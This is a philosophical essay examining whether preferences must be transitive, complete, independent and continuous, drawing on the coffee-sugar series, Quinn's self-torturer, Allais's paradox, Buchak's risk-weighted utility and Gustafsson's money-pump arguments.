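A standard example against transitivity uses 1,000 cups of coffee. The first has no sugar, the second has one grain, and so on up to 999 grains. A drinker who can't taste the difference one grain makes is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. The example counts only against the transitivity of indifference, since all her strict preferences can favour less sugar.

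Davidson and colleagues answered examples of this kind by arguing that if the drinker holds all neighbouring cups equal in value, she will make even trades along the series until she has a cup she considers worse than her first. She must therefore believe that at least one pair of neighbours differs in value, though she needn't be able to tell which. That is a fair demand on her beliefs about the cups, but less clearly one on her preferences, because she doesn't mind which of two neighbours she gets, and a threshold like the one for Mira's journey times describes her accurately.

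In 1987 the philosopher Schumm used unnoticed differences to produce a circle of *strict* preferences, in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in full. Someone is choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each of which contains a red, a green and a blue ball. She likes the red ball in box 1 better than the one in box 2, and finds the green and blue balls in the two boxes equally attractive. Boxes 2 and 3 seem to her to differ only in their green balls, and she likes the one in box 2 better. Boxes 3 and 1 seem to differ only in their blue balls, and she likes the one in box 3 better. So she prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3 and box 3 to box 1.

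Someone defending transitivity can tell her to use more of her evidence. She likes the red ball in box 1 better than the one in box 2 and can't distinguish either from the one in box 3, which suggests that the third ball lies between the other two. If it lies exactly halfway, we can score the red balls in boxes 1, 2 and 3 as 2, 0 and 1, assuming she notices differences of two points but not of one. By the same reasoning, the green balls score 1, 2 and 0, and the blue balls 0, 1 and 2. Each box totals 3, so she should be indifferent among them, and her preferences would no longer be circular. This may be good advice, but anyone who gives it concedes that she had circular preferences before she took it, and for reasons that are easy to follow.

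### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn added payments to a series of unnoticeable differences. A person, whom later writers call Alice, wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. She first tries the settings freely and can't feel any difference between neighbouring ones. Then, each week, she may turn the dial up one setting and receive $10,000, but she may never turn it down. Every step seems worth taking, yet at 1,000 the pain is so terrible that she would give back all the money to return to 0, so her strict preferences form a cycle of 1,001 settings.

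In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) argue that the story contradicts itself. Suppose Alice repeatedly writes down how she feels at each setting, using labels such as "no discomfort" and "mild pain", and counts two settings as feeling the same if she uses each label equally often at both. If every setting felt the same as the one before it, setting 1,000 would feel the same as setting 0. It doesn't, so at least two adjacent settings must feel different. For instance, Alice might have $100,000 and an 18% chance of feeling slight discomfort at any given moment at setting 10, and $110,000 and a 19% chance at setting 11. She doesn't need unlimited powers of discrimination for there to be such a difference, since even a meter that displays only whole kilovolts must change its reading at some point as the voltage rises.

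The philosopher Erik Carlson had already revised the example to avoid this problem. In his version, a step may make the pain worse, but always by so little that $10,000 seems to outweigh it. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that Alice is using a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein had studied. When two options are similar in one respect and clearly different in another, people often disregard the similar respect and decide by the other. Alice disregards the difference in pain at each of 1,000 steps and considers it only when she compares the last setting with the first. Mr S. could be doing the same thing, disregarding a $500 difference twice and then deciding by a $1,000 difference.

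Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest correcting the mistake by having Alice compare each setting with setting 0 and put a price on the difference. She might need to be paid $60,000 to be as content staying at setting 0 as moving to setting 11, but be willing to pay $50,000 to avoid moving to setting 749. Setting 11 is then better for her than setting 749. Ranking the settings by these amounts gives a transitive order.

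The method would produce a transitive order for anyone, since it requires answers in numbers, so transitivity alone is no evidence that the order is right. Voorhoeve and Binmore therefore want Alice to repeat the exercise from another starting point, such as setting 1,000, and to compare distant settings directly. Where her answers conflict, she should revise those she trusts least. This is a persuasive account of why she should reconsider her preferences. It also traces her original preferences to a shortcut that real people use and that often saves them effort, which makes it hard to maintain that she had no preferences until she corrected them.

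### Torture and hangnails

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin use long series of states to question whether even "better than" is transitive. In a version that Baumann describes, the series starts with three days of severe torture. Each later state is slightly less painful than the one before but lasts much longer, so it seems worse. The series ends with a hangnail that lasts for a very long time, which seems better than the torture. If all these judgments are right, "better than" is circular, which contradicts Broome's view. Anyone whose preferences follow these judgments also has circular strict preferences.

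Temkin explains this by suggesting that some values may be *essentially comparative*, meaning that the factors that matter in comparing two alternatives may vary with the alternatives. Dancy quotes this definition in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*. For example, duration might matter a great deal in comparing two similar pains but hardly at all in comparing torture with a hangnail. Baumann, who also rejects transitivity, finds this explanation too easy, because it is no surprise that the results fail to form an order if the criteria change from one comparison to the next. Baumann also doubts that anyone can trade the intensity of a pain against its duration as precisely as the series requires.

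Voorhoeve and Binmore's diagnosis also applies here. Neighbouring pains are similar in intensity, so people may neglect intensity and judge by duration. Someone who gave intensity full weight at every step might find a step at which the longer, milder pain is no worse. The other way to keep transitivity is to accept that a long enough hangnail is worse than three days of torture. Either way, a defender of transitivity has to reject a judgment that many people find obvious, and can only reply that transitivity is more obvious.

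### Fred's lunch

In Baumann's own example, Fred has only three options: a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4 or a saltimbocca (a veal dish) for $6. He hardly cares about a difference of $2, so he prefers the spaghetti to the pizza and the saltimbocca to the spaghetti. But a difference of $4 matters to him, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca.

Baumann gives each change a score for taste and a score for money, and Fred prefers the change if the sum is positive. Going from pizza to spaghetti gains 0.3 in taste and loses 0.001 in money, and going from spaghetti to saltimbocca does the same. Going from saltimbocca to pizza loses 0.6 in taste but gains 0.799 in money. The three sums are 0.299, 0.299 and 0.199, so Fred prefers every change.

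The taste scores add up around the circle (0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6), but the money scores don't. If they did, going back to the pizza would gain only 0.002 in money, and Fred would keep the saltimbocca. So the example depends on letting $4 count 799 times as much as $2. Baumann insists that Fred, unlike the coffee drinker with her grain of sugar, notices the $2. Baumann also insists that Fred is not irrational, because he can't do any better and nobody ought to do what they can't. But that argument treats his three preferences as fixed. Fred can see that two differences of $2 make a difference of $4, and he could revise one of his preferences accordingly.

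Baumann acknowledges another problem with circular preferences. Suppose Fred lets chance decide his lunch, with three equally likely results. Plan 1 gives him saltimbocca on the first result, spaghetti on the second and pizza on the third. Plan 2 gives him spaghetti, pizza and saltimbocca respectively. Whatever the result, he prefers what Plan 1 gives him. Yet both plans give him each dish with a probability of one third, so it seems absurd to prefer one plan to the other. But if he has no preference between them, he must give up the principle that one should prefer an option that turns out better in every case. Baumann accepts that the principle needs modifying.

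Baumann keeps the transitivity requirement for preferences based on one criterion. If Kurt cares only about taste, and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana, it is hard to understand him. The usual examples are simple ones like Kurt's fruit, which may explain why the commenter found intransitive preference inconceivable. Mr S., Thoma and Fred, however, each care about more than one thing.

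### Whether anyone can break the rule

If premise 1 is true, it makes no sense to advise Mr S. or Alice to revise their circular preferences, because they have none. Davidson's 1985 essay contains an answer to this problem. He regretted trying to get the tenant to admit that he ought to follow decision theory, because he thought that everyone who has attitudes already mostly follows its principles. We identify a belief or desire partly by its relations to others. Someone who believes that it is about to rain and wants to stay dry will tend to take an umbrella, and if enough such connections were missing, we would have no reason to attribute that belief. When a person's other attitudes are mostly coherent, we can recognize a lapse and call it irrational by the person's own standards. Davidson added that there is no fixed list of basic principles and no sharp limit to the lapses we can understand.

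This makes irrational preferences possible, but it weakens premise 1 so that transitivity has to hold only for most sets of three options. The theorems require it for every set. Suppose someone ranks ten options, and all her preferences follow this ranking except that she prefers the third option to the first. Of the 120 possible sets of three options, only one, the top three, violates transitivity. She is about as coherent as people get, yet no utility function fits her preferences. The commenter could say that one fits approximately, but the claim was that preferences, to whatever degree people have them, satisfy the axioms.

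Grüne-Yanoff objects to Davidson's background condition itself. To explain an action by someone's attitudes, one has to show how the attitudes led to the action by some general rule that doesn't permit just anything. The rule need not be a good one. One of Grüne-Yanoff's examples is an experiment with four cards showing A, B, 2 and 3. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the subjects had to say which cards they must turn over to check that every card with an A has an even number on its back. The right answer is the A and the 3, but most chose only the A. We can explain their choice by supposing that they follow a faulty rule, which takes them from "this card has an A" to "its number should be even" but not from "this number is odd" to "there should be no A".

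Davidson could answer that these subjects understood the instructions and wanted to follow them, so there was plenty of coherence in the background. That seems right, and the example doesn't refute his general view. But it doesn't follow that the background has to include transitivity. Grüne-Yanoff cites a theory by Schwartz that derives choices from intransitive preferences and allows for widespread violations of transitivity. Mr S.'s choices are easy to explain this way. He chooses by rank unless the salaries differ by $1,000 or more, and one could use that rule to predict his choice between any two posts in the department.

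### A theory with numbers for pairs

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a mathematical theory that allows circular preferences, which Baumann cites in support of his view. The theory assigns a number to each pair of options rather than to each option. The number for x and y, in that order, is φ(x, y). It is positive if the person prefers x to y and zero if she is indifferent. Reversing the order reverses the sign, so φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). To compare two lotteries, one takes the probability-weighted average of φ over all the pairs of outcomes they could produce.

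Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) is the utility of x minus the utility of y. For any three options x, y and z, the differences φ(x, y), φ(y, z) and φ(z, x) add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. Fishburn's theory doesn't require φ to be a difference in utilities, so all three numbers can be positive.

Suppose Mr S.'s preferences between the jobs all have strength 1, and the department head offers to draw lots, with an equal chance of each job. Compared with the full professorship, the possible results are the same job (0), the associate professorship (−1) and the assistant professorship (+1), which average 0. The same holds for the other two jobs, so he is indifferent between the draw and any of them. The draw is therefore an option to which he prefers no other. According to the 1955 argument, he had no such option. But once he has drawn a job, he will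 prefer one of the others.

Fishburn's numbers measure how strongly a person prefers one member of a pair to the other, which is the kind of meaning Davidson allowed that someone might find or invent. A consistent theory of circular preferences makes it hard to dismiss them as a contradiction in terms, like a four-sided triangle, but the mathematics can't establish that anyone has such preferences or that having them is reasonable.

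## Whether preferences must cover every pair of options and every risk

According to premise 2, anyone who has preferences satisfies completeness, independence and continuity. Someone could avoid every kind of circular preference and still violate any of these axioms, so the commenter needs a separate argument for each.

Completeness has had critics from the beginning. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" whether the assumption was an appropriate idealization. Aumann found completeness, unlike the other axioms, hard to accept even as a standard for rational people. *Consequences of comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2021) quotes both.

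### A raise of ten dollars

The usual argument against completeness is the *small-improvement argument*, which the philosopher Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) discusses a version by the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang about a career as a clarinettist and one as a lawyer.

Suppose Mira could become either an orchestral clarinetist or a lawyer. She would enjoy music more, but law is secure and would let her help people. However long she thinks about it, she doesn't prefer either career. Now suppose the orchestra raises its offer by $10 a year. She prefers the clarinet career with the raise to the same career without it, but she still has no preference between the better-paid clarinet career and law. If she had been indifferent between the original careers, she should now prefer the better-paid clarinet career to law, because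 whatever she prefers to one of two options she is indifferent between, she should also prefer to the other. So she neither prefers one of the original careers nor is indifferent between them, which means her preferences are incomplete.

The argument relies on transitivity. One could reject it by saying that Mira is indifferent both before and after the raise, and that her indifference is intransitive, as it was when she ignored small differences between journey times. A defender of premise 1 can't say this, and it also describes her badly. She ignored three minutes because they didn't matter to her, whereas a $5,000 raise would matter a good deal and might still leave her without a preference between music and law.

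### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. Raz holds that the careers are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. If so, Mira's lack of a preference is a reasonable response to the careers, and more thought won't remove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example of a gap in preferences that may be impossible to close, in which a person can't say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

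In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues instead that two things can be *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Chang explains in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that the argument works by elimination. It has to rule out that one career is better but we don't know which, that the comparison is vague, and that the careers are incomparable.

Chang uses a *chaining argument* to rule out incomparability. In Mira's case, it starts with a law career so dull and badly paid that the clarinet career is plainly better. A series of tiny improvements then turns it into the law career she could have. Chang argues that a tiny improvement can't make two comparable careers incomparable, so the final law career must still be comparable with the clarinet career. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with".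 One could similarly argue that a single grain of sand is a heap, because removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. Chang had anticipated the objection and argued that "is comparable with" isn't vague, but Elson finds that defence unsuccessful.

Broome's account also centres on vagueness. He thinks nothing is incomparable, but it can be vague which of two things is better, as it can be vague whether a man is bald. If the clarinettist's salary rises from almost nothing to a fortune, law is better at first and music is better by the end. If there were a zone of incomparability in between, its upper edge would presumably be vague, since no single dollar could make the difference. At some salary near that edge, it would be false that law is better and unclear whether music is better. But Broome holds that if law is definitely not better than music, and it isn't definitely false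 that music is better than law, then music is better, so the case would not be unclear after all. A zone of incomparability would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, and Broome concludes that there is no such zone.

Dorr and colleagues agree with the conclusion but reject Broome's principle. Suppose a sculptor is halfway through soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, so it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue's original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is unclear whether the statue is heavier. Broome's principle implies that it is. But the statue is certainly not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, and it is unclear whether they are heavier than the statue, so the principle implies that they are. The statue's weight would then lie between the weight of the original bronze and the weight of the bronze plus the crown,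 as if only part of the crown belonged to the statue, which is absurd.

The small-improvement argument isn't enough to show which of these accounts is right, and Chang accepts that it is consistent with vagueness. But the accounts have different consequences for utility functions. If the careers are incomparable, there is nothing wrong with a gap in Mira's preferences. If they are on a par, and her attitude reflects this, a single utility function still can't represent it, because one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

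Of the three accounts, vagueness helps the commenter most. Perhaps every way of making Mira's preferences precise gives a complete ranking, and the only thing indefinite is which ranking is hers. Even then she has no single utility function, since several would fit her equally well. And a view about value doesn't settle what people's attitudes must be like. Dorr and colleagues note that Broome, who thinks that one of two careers must be better or the two equal, seems willing to deny that rational people must have complete preferences.

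### Choosing without a best option

One defence of completeness is that people have to choose. Mira will end up in one career or the other, and to choose for a reason, she apparently needs to rank them.

Sen (2016) argues in *Reason and Justice* that reasoned choice doesn't require ranking every pair of options, because choosing a *maximal* option is enough. An option is maximal if no other is better, and *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other. Every optimal option is maximal, but if two options are unranked against each other and both beat everything else, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

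In Sen's example, terrorists threaten to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and also to kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf can prevent only one of these attacks. After reasoning as far as he can, he finds neither choice at least as good as the other. He still has many definite preferences. For instance, he would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria. His reasoning rules out every option worse than these two, and he can sensibly take either.

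Some gaps might close with more time or information, and Sen calls these *tentative*. In the old story, Buridan's ass starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better. One probably was, but an ass that can't tell which should eat from either. Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) notes more generally that people may have to choose before they have finished judging.

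Sen also denies that a gap in a ranking leaves any question unanswered. The claim that saving the city is at least as good as saving the people is false, and so is the reverse claim. Anyone who insists that at least one of them must be true needs a reason, and the fact that a complete ranking would make decisions easier is not a reason.

A defender of completeness could reply that a person prefers whichever option she chooses, so her choices fill any gaps in her preferences. Dorr and colleagues attribute a view of this kind to Savage, who seems to have identified preferring one option to another with being disposed to choose it. But this view causes trouble for premise 1. Suppose Mira would pick the original clarinet career over law, and law over the clarinet career with the raise, both times arbitrarily because she has nothing to go on. She would also choose the clarinet career with the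 raise over the one without. If these choices all express preferences, her preferences form a circle. So if the commenter counts every pick as a preference, Mira may end up with the intransitive preferences that the commenter found inconceivable.

### The argument from language

Dorr and colleagues hold that everyone, rational or not, has complete preferences. Their argument starts from how people reason with "more" and "as", and doesn't appeal to choice. From "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" it seems to follow that Kyle's paper is better. This inference would be a mistake if the papers could be incomparable, because Taylor's paper could then fail to be as good as Kyle's without Kyle's being better. People aren't tempted to reason this way about other relations. For example, nobody concludes from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that your computer is part of my carburettor.

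Dorr and colleagues argue that the best explanation is a principle they call *Comparability*: if two things can be assessed for a quality at all, at least one of them has as much of it as the other. They use conditionals to test a possible objection, that anyone who compares two papers simply takes it for granted that they are comparable. Someone who says "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down, he would take it to a special garage" takes it for granted that Ryan has a Ferrari. But "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A minus" sounds fine even if one paper is better written and the other more accurate, so that an opponent would suspect that they are incomparable. Someone who says this doesn't seem to take it for granted that the papers are comparable.

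They also argue that incomparability, once admitted, would be too widespread. If a clarinet career remains incomparable with some law career after a $10 raise, the same should be true at every salary. One could then get from a terrible career to a wonderful one through a chain in which each career is incomparable with the next. But the inference "Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, so Kara is healthier than Sam" seems valid, and by the same pattern any good career is better than any career that isn't good. The chain must include a good career next to one that isn't good, and these two can't be incomparable. Anyone who believes in incomparability would have to say that it never crosses the line between good and not good, or the line between very good and merely good, though nothing about clarinet and law careers gives us reason to expect this.

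Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to this argument and defend the possibility of incomparable values. The natural objection is to the inference that if one thing is good and another is not, the first must be better. This inference is compelling when the two things are alike. It is less obvious that a law career that barely counts as good must be better than a clarinet career that falls just short of good.

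Dorr and colleagues need a further step to reach preferences, because "prefer" isn't a form of "more". They propose that Mira prefers one thing to another if and only if she likes it more. "She likes the vanilla more than the chocolate, but she doesn't prefer the vanilla" sounds like a contradiction. The natural way to say "I prefer tea to coffee" in Finnish means "I like tea more than coffee", and in Irish it means roughly "tea is better with me than coffee". Some philosophers equate preferring something with *judging* it better, which allows gaps in preferences because a person can suspend judgment. Dorr and colleagues object that "I prefer vanilla to chocolate, although I'm not sure it's better" makes sense.

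If preferring is liking more, and Comparability holds, then either Mira liked music or law more all along, or she liked them equally until the $10 gave her a preference without her noticing. She doesn't know which is true, just as people choosing dinner often don't know whether they like one cuisine more than another.

The same reasoning would establish premise 1, because "more" is transitive. Everyone's preferences over a finite list would then be complete and transitive, and so would have an ordinal utility function. This argument is much better than the commenter's appeal to intuition. But if we accept it, we have to say that Mr S. doesn't really like each of the three jobs more than the next, whatever he says and however he chooses. Dorr and colleagues point out that most philosophers think it obvious that irrational people can have circular preferences. Those philosophers should doubt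 that preferring one option to another always means liking it more, and without that link the argument about language doesn't apply to preference.

Dorr and colleagues don't hold that understanding comparative words requires accepting their principles. On their view, someone who says that she has no preference between music and law, and that she isn't indifferent either, may be wrong, but she isn't misusing the word "preference". Comparability concerns only pairs of things, so it doesn't imply that people must treat risks as independence and continuity require.

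### Allais's two problems

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that have troubled expected utility theory ever since. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
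| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Thoma and Weisberg (2017) report in *Risk writ large* that most people prefer A to B, and that many of them also prefer D to C. A guarantees a fortune, and to them a 10% chance of $5 million doesn't seem worth even a 1% risk of ending up with nothing. When they choose between C and D, they will probably get nothing either way, so an extra 1% risk seems worth taking for the chance of a much larger prize.

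No expected utility function fits both answers. Write *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(5) for the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million. If someone prefers A to B, then

*u*(1) > 0.01 *u*(0) + 0.89 *u*(1) + 0.10 *u*(5).

Subtracting 0.89 *u*(1) from both sides gives

0.11 *u*(1) > 0.01 *u*(0) + 0.10 *u*(5).

If the same person prefers D to C, then

0.90 *u*(0) + 0.10 *u*(5) > 0.89 *u*(0) + 0.11 *u*(1).

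Subtracting 0.89 *u*(0) from both sides gives

0.01 *u*(0) + 0.10 *u*(5) > 0.11 *u*(1).

This is the reverse of the earlier result, so the two can't both be true, whatever the three utilities are. The contradiction remains even if a fifth million is worth less to people than the first.

The last column of the table covers tickets 12 to 100, which pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Without that column, A is identical to C, and B to D. Independence requires people to disregard the column, but those who give the common answers care whether its 89 tickets pay a million dollars or nothing.

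Some defenders of expected utility describe the outcomes in more detail, for example by counting the regret of having given up a guaranteed million as part of the outcome. Others say that the common answers are irrational. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, remarks that the mismatch between theory and practice may not matter if the theory is about how people ought to choose. That is fair, but it doesn't support premise 2, which says that people who break the axiom have no preferences. Savage himself first gave the common answers and later changed his mind, and it would be odd to say that he had no preferences until then.

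### Giving less weight to small chances

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, on which the common answers can be rational. It is easier to understand after calculating ordinary expected utility in an unusual way. The calculation starts with the utility of a gamble's worst outcome. For each better outcome in turn, it adds the increase in utility over the one before, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1 million and $5 million, B starts at 0. It has a 99% chance of at least $1 million, which adds 0.99 × 1, and a 10% chance of $5 million, which adds 0.10 × 1. The total is 1.09, the same as the probability-weighted average.

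Buchak's theory changes only the multipliers. Before multiplying, one applies a *risk function* r to each chance. If r(*p*) is less than *p* for every chance short of certainty, the person is averse to risk, because possible gains above the worst outcome count for less. Buchak's main example is r(*p*) = *p*², which turns a chance of 0.99 into 0.9801 and a chance of 0.10 into 0.01. The four options then score as follows:

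| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with r(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09 | 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 |

The risk-weighted scores rank A above B and D above C, as many people do. The same formula fits Omar, who values a lottery halfway between its average and its worst outcome, if his risk function halves every probability below 1. With these utilities, he would also choose A and D.

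Thoma and Weisberg doubt that Buchak's theory succeeds on its own terms. Expected utility theory lets us group outcomes without changing a gamble's score, provided each group gets the average utility of its members. In Buchak's theory, grouping can change the score. With r(*p*) = *p*², a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 scores 5/9. If we merge the two worse outcomes and give the merged outcome its own risk-weighted value of ¼, the gamble scores only 4/9. Buchak therefore says we must apply the theory to final outcomes, which include everything the person cares about. But $1 million isn't a final outcome, because someone who receives it can still fall ill or lose the money.

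Thoma and Weisberg represent this uncertainty by replacing each prize with a bell curve centred on its utility. They choose a narrow curve, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so a million dollars shifts how well life is likely to go by five standard deviations. A now scores 0.887 and B scores 0.900, while D still scores higher than C, at −0.073 against −0.079. The theory no longer recommends the common answer to the first choice, because even A has become a gamble.

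They also tried other powers of *p* as risk functions and found none that restored both common answers at that standard deviation. At a standard deviation of 0.1, powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9 work, but that means being almost certain that bad luck will never cost one the equivalent of a million dollars. These powers are also more cautious than *p*², which is already very cautious. If utility is proportional to money, someone whose risk function is *p*² would turn down a coin toss that could lose her $100 or win her $299. Ordinary people give the common answers, so it would be surprising if those answers depended on such a special combination of attitudes. Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017) responds to this criticism.

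The objection is also relevant to the commenter's view, because a utility function over whole universes is about final outcomes. But it doesn't support a return to expected utility theory. If Thoma and Weisberg are right, Buchak's theory may fail to explain why people choose A and D once we describe the outcomes in full. People still make those choices, and if we treat the prizes as sums of money, as most people do, Buchak's formula can match them but no expected utility function can.

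### What continuity excludes

Continuity forbids Mira to treat any outcome as infinitely better or worse than another.

Suppose the three outcomes are that Mira gains £10, that nothing changes, and that she dies. Continuity implies that, at some risk of death, she is indifferent between taking the risk for £10 and leaving things as they are. People often accept a small risk of death when they drive across town to save £10, though the trade sounds callous when stated. If Mira is indifferent at a risk of one in ten million, and we set the utility of no change at 0 and of gaining £10 at 1, then the utility of death is about −10 million.

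Priya, on the other hand, is like the person in the earlier example who considered money only when the chances of death were equal. She won't accept any additional risk of death for £10. No finite number for death is low enough to represent this. If death counts as −10 million, the gamble would be worth taking at a risk of one in a hundred million, and any other finite number fails in the same way at some small enough risk. Minus infinity doesn't work either, because any chance of death would then bring the average down to minus infinity. A risk of one in a million would be as bad as certain death, which Priya doesn't believe.

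Her ranking is still simple. We can describe it exactly with two expected utility functions, one for survival and one for money, using the second only to break ties in the first. Most people aren't like Priya, and her preferences might make everyday life difficult. But they are clear, and she can explain them.

It is also hard to see how anyone could tell that a person violates continuity. If the smallest risk Priya has ever refused is one in a billion, a utility of −2 billion for death would explain all her refusals. So economists lose little by assuming continuity. But if no finite record of a person's choices could show whether she satisfies an axiom, our ordinary confidence that she has preferences can't depend on her satisfying it.

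### Which utility functions remain

So Premise 2 is false unless "preference" has a narrower meaning than usual. Mira prefers the better-paid clarinet career to the worse-paid one even if she can't rank either against law. Someone who chooses A and D prefers both to their alternatives, and Priya prefers staying alive to £10. The commenter's hedge about approximation doesn't fit these people well. Mira may still be unable to rank the clarinet careers against law after thinking about it as much as she can, and people who give Allais's common answers have a reason for treating certainty differently.

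None of the three has an expected utility function, which is the kind the commenter invoked. Someone who, like Omar, violates only independence can still have an ordinal utility function over lotteries, such as Buchak's risk-weighted scores. Mira's preferences require a set of functions, and Priya's require two functions in a fixed order. If all of these count as "a utility function", the commenter can say that all three people have one. But the commenter's requirement would then no longer include the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and it would not specify a single quantity for an AI to maximize.

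## Whether breaking the axioms leads to certain loss

The commenter could grant that Mr S., Mira and Priya have preferences and still say those preferences are flawed, because a trader could take their money and give them nothing in return. This is the money-pump argument, the best-known attempt to show that rejecting the axioms leads to absurdity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in the 1920s that someone whose choices broke certain axioms would buy a bet that loses money whatever happens.

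### The department head's offers

Mr S. prefers the full professorship to the associate one, the associate to the assistant, and the assistant to the full. As Davidson and colleagues tell the story, he is about to become an assistant professor when the department head offers him the associate post for $25. He pays, and the head then sells him the full professorship for another $25. As Mr S. walks away, the head remembers that he would rather be an assistant professor, and offers to arrange that too. If he pays the same again, his position is as follows:

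| | Job he holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Assistant professor | $0 |
| After the first trade | Associate professor | $25 |
| After the second trade | Full professor | $50 |
| After the third trade | Assistant professor | $75 |

Mr S. has the job he started with and $75 less. The head can begin again. After 100 rounds, Mr S. would have paid $7,500, more than a year's salary in any of the three posts.

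The story assumes that if he prefers a job, he will pay to get it. But someone might choose chicken over steak when offered both and still not bother to pay a penny to swap steak for chicken. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so a small enough payment is always worth making. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) tells readers who doubt this to imagine a stronger preference, such as not wanting their house to burn down. That helps with a single preference, but a pump needs every preference in the circle to be worth more than the payment and the trouble of swapping, so it may not work when the preferences are all very slight.

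The story also assumes that Mr S.'s preferences stay the same. Davidson and colleagues accept that if he changed his mind about the full and assistant posts after the first two trades, his choices would not show irrational preferences. He would have paid for changing his mind, as people do when they rebook a flight.

The money-pump argument also assumes that one can always add money to the options without changing the preferences between them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a stamp collector pays 10 cents for each swap. For the pump to run forever, she must always be willing to pay 10 cents for the next stamp, however much she has already spent. A collector who grew more careful as her money ran out would eventually stop, though she might have lost a lot by then.

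Finally, Mr S. treats each offer as if it were the last.

### Seeing the trades coming

Suppose he knows that the head will make these three offers and will stop as soon as he refuses one. He can then work backwards. If he reaches the third offer, he will accept it and end up as an assistant professor who has paid $75. So at the second offer he is choosing between that outcome and remaining an associate professor who has paid $25. He prefers to remain an associate professor, so he will refuse. At the first offer, then, he is choosing between an assistant professorship for nothing and an associate professorship for $25. He buys the associate professorship and stops there. The pump fails because he has paid only once, for a job he prefers to the one he had.

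Gustafsson rebuilt the argument for people who reason like this. In the new version Mr S. starts as a full professor, and the head makes three different offers:

1. Mr S. can pay $25 to keep his job and hear no more about it.
2. If he refuses, he can exchange his job for the associate professorship, free of charge.
3. If he refuses that too, he can exchange his job for the assistant professorship, also free.

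At the third offer he would take the assistant professorship, which he prefers to the full professorship. So at the second offer he is in effect choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and would take the associate. At the first offer he is therefore choosing between paying $25 to be a full professor and being an associate professor. He prefers the full professorship even at that price, so he pays. Yet he could have kept it for nothing by refusing all three offers.

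This time Mr S. pays because of his foresight. An earlier repair, in which the head repeats offers that Mr S. has refused, required him to trust his own judgment even after he had made a mistake. Here, every choice he predicts would end the offers, so he has to trust his judgment only as long as he has made no mistakes. Gustafsson also describes a longer version that costs the victim more than $1 million.

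One might object that the $25 is worth paying, since it saves Mr S. from a swap he would regret. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational given Mr S.'s preferences, but he faults the preferences because, being circular, they leave Mr S. unable to rely on himself to refuse the later offers.

Mr S. may never meet such a department head, so the "certain loss" is certain only in an imaginary case. Gustafsson doesn't claim that circular preferences are harmful in practice. The argument relies on the principle that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck.

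But some imaginary cases cause trouble even for people who satisfy all the axioms. Suppose a trader makes an endless series of offers, each of which adds to your winnings, but anyone who accepts them all must return everything and pay a fee. Wherever you stop, accepting one more offer would have been better. Gustafsson replies that foresight still protects a person with orderly preferences from paying the fee, because someone who expected to accept every later offer would refuse the first. But Gustafsson admits that nobody in this situation can avoid passing up a certain gain. The argument therefore works only if paying for what you could have kept is a sign of irrationality and passing up a certain gain is not. Otherwise, people who satisfy all the axioms would also count as irrational.

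### Sticking to a plan

Mr S. could also decide at the start to refuse all three offers, and then do so. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*. It would leave him a full professor with his $25.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson ignores this possibility by treating people as if they had no memory. Gustafsson's agents can remember what has happened, but he assumes that it shouldn't affect their choices, because only the options they can still reach should matter.

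A resolute Mr S. runs into difficulty at the third offer, where he has planned to refuse the assistant professorship but prefers it. If he refuses, he acts against his preference. He could defend this by saying that the plan gets him a better result than having no plan would. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to make the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it, since he can now get a job he likes better by abandoning it.

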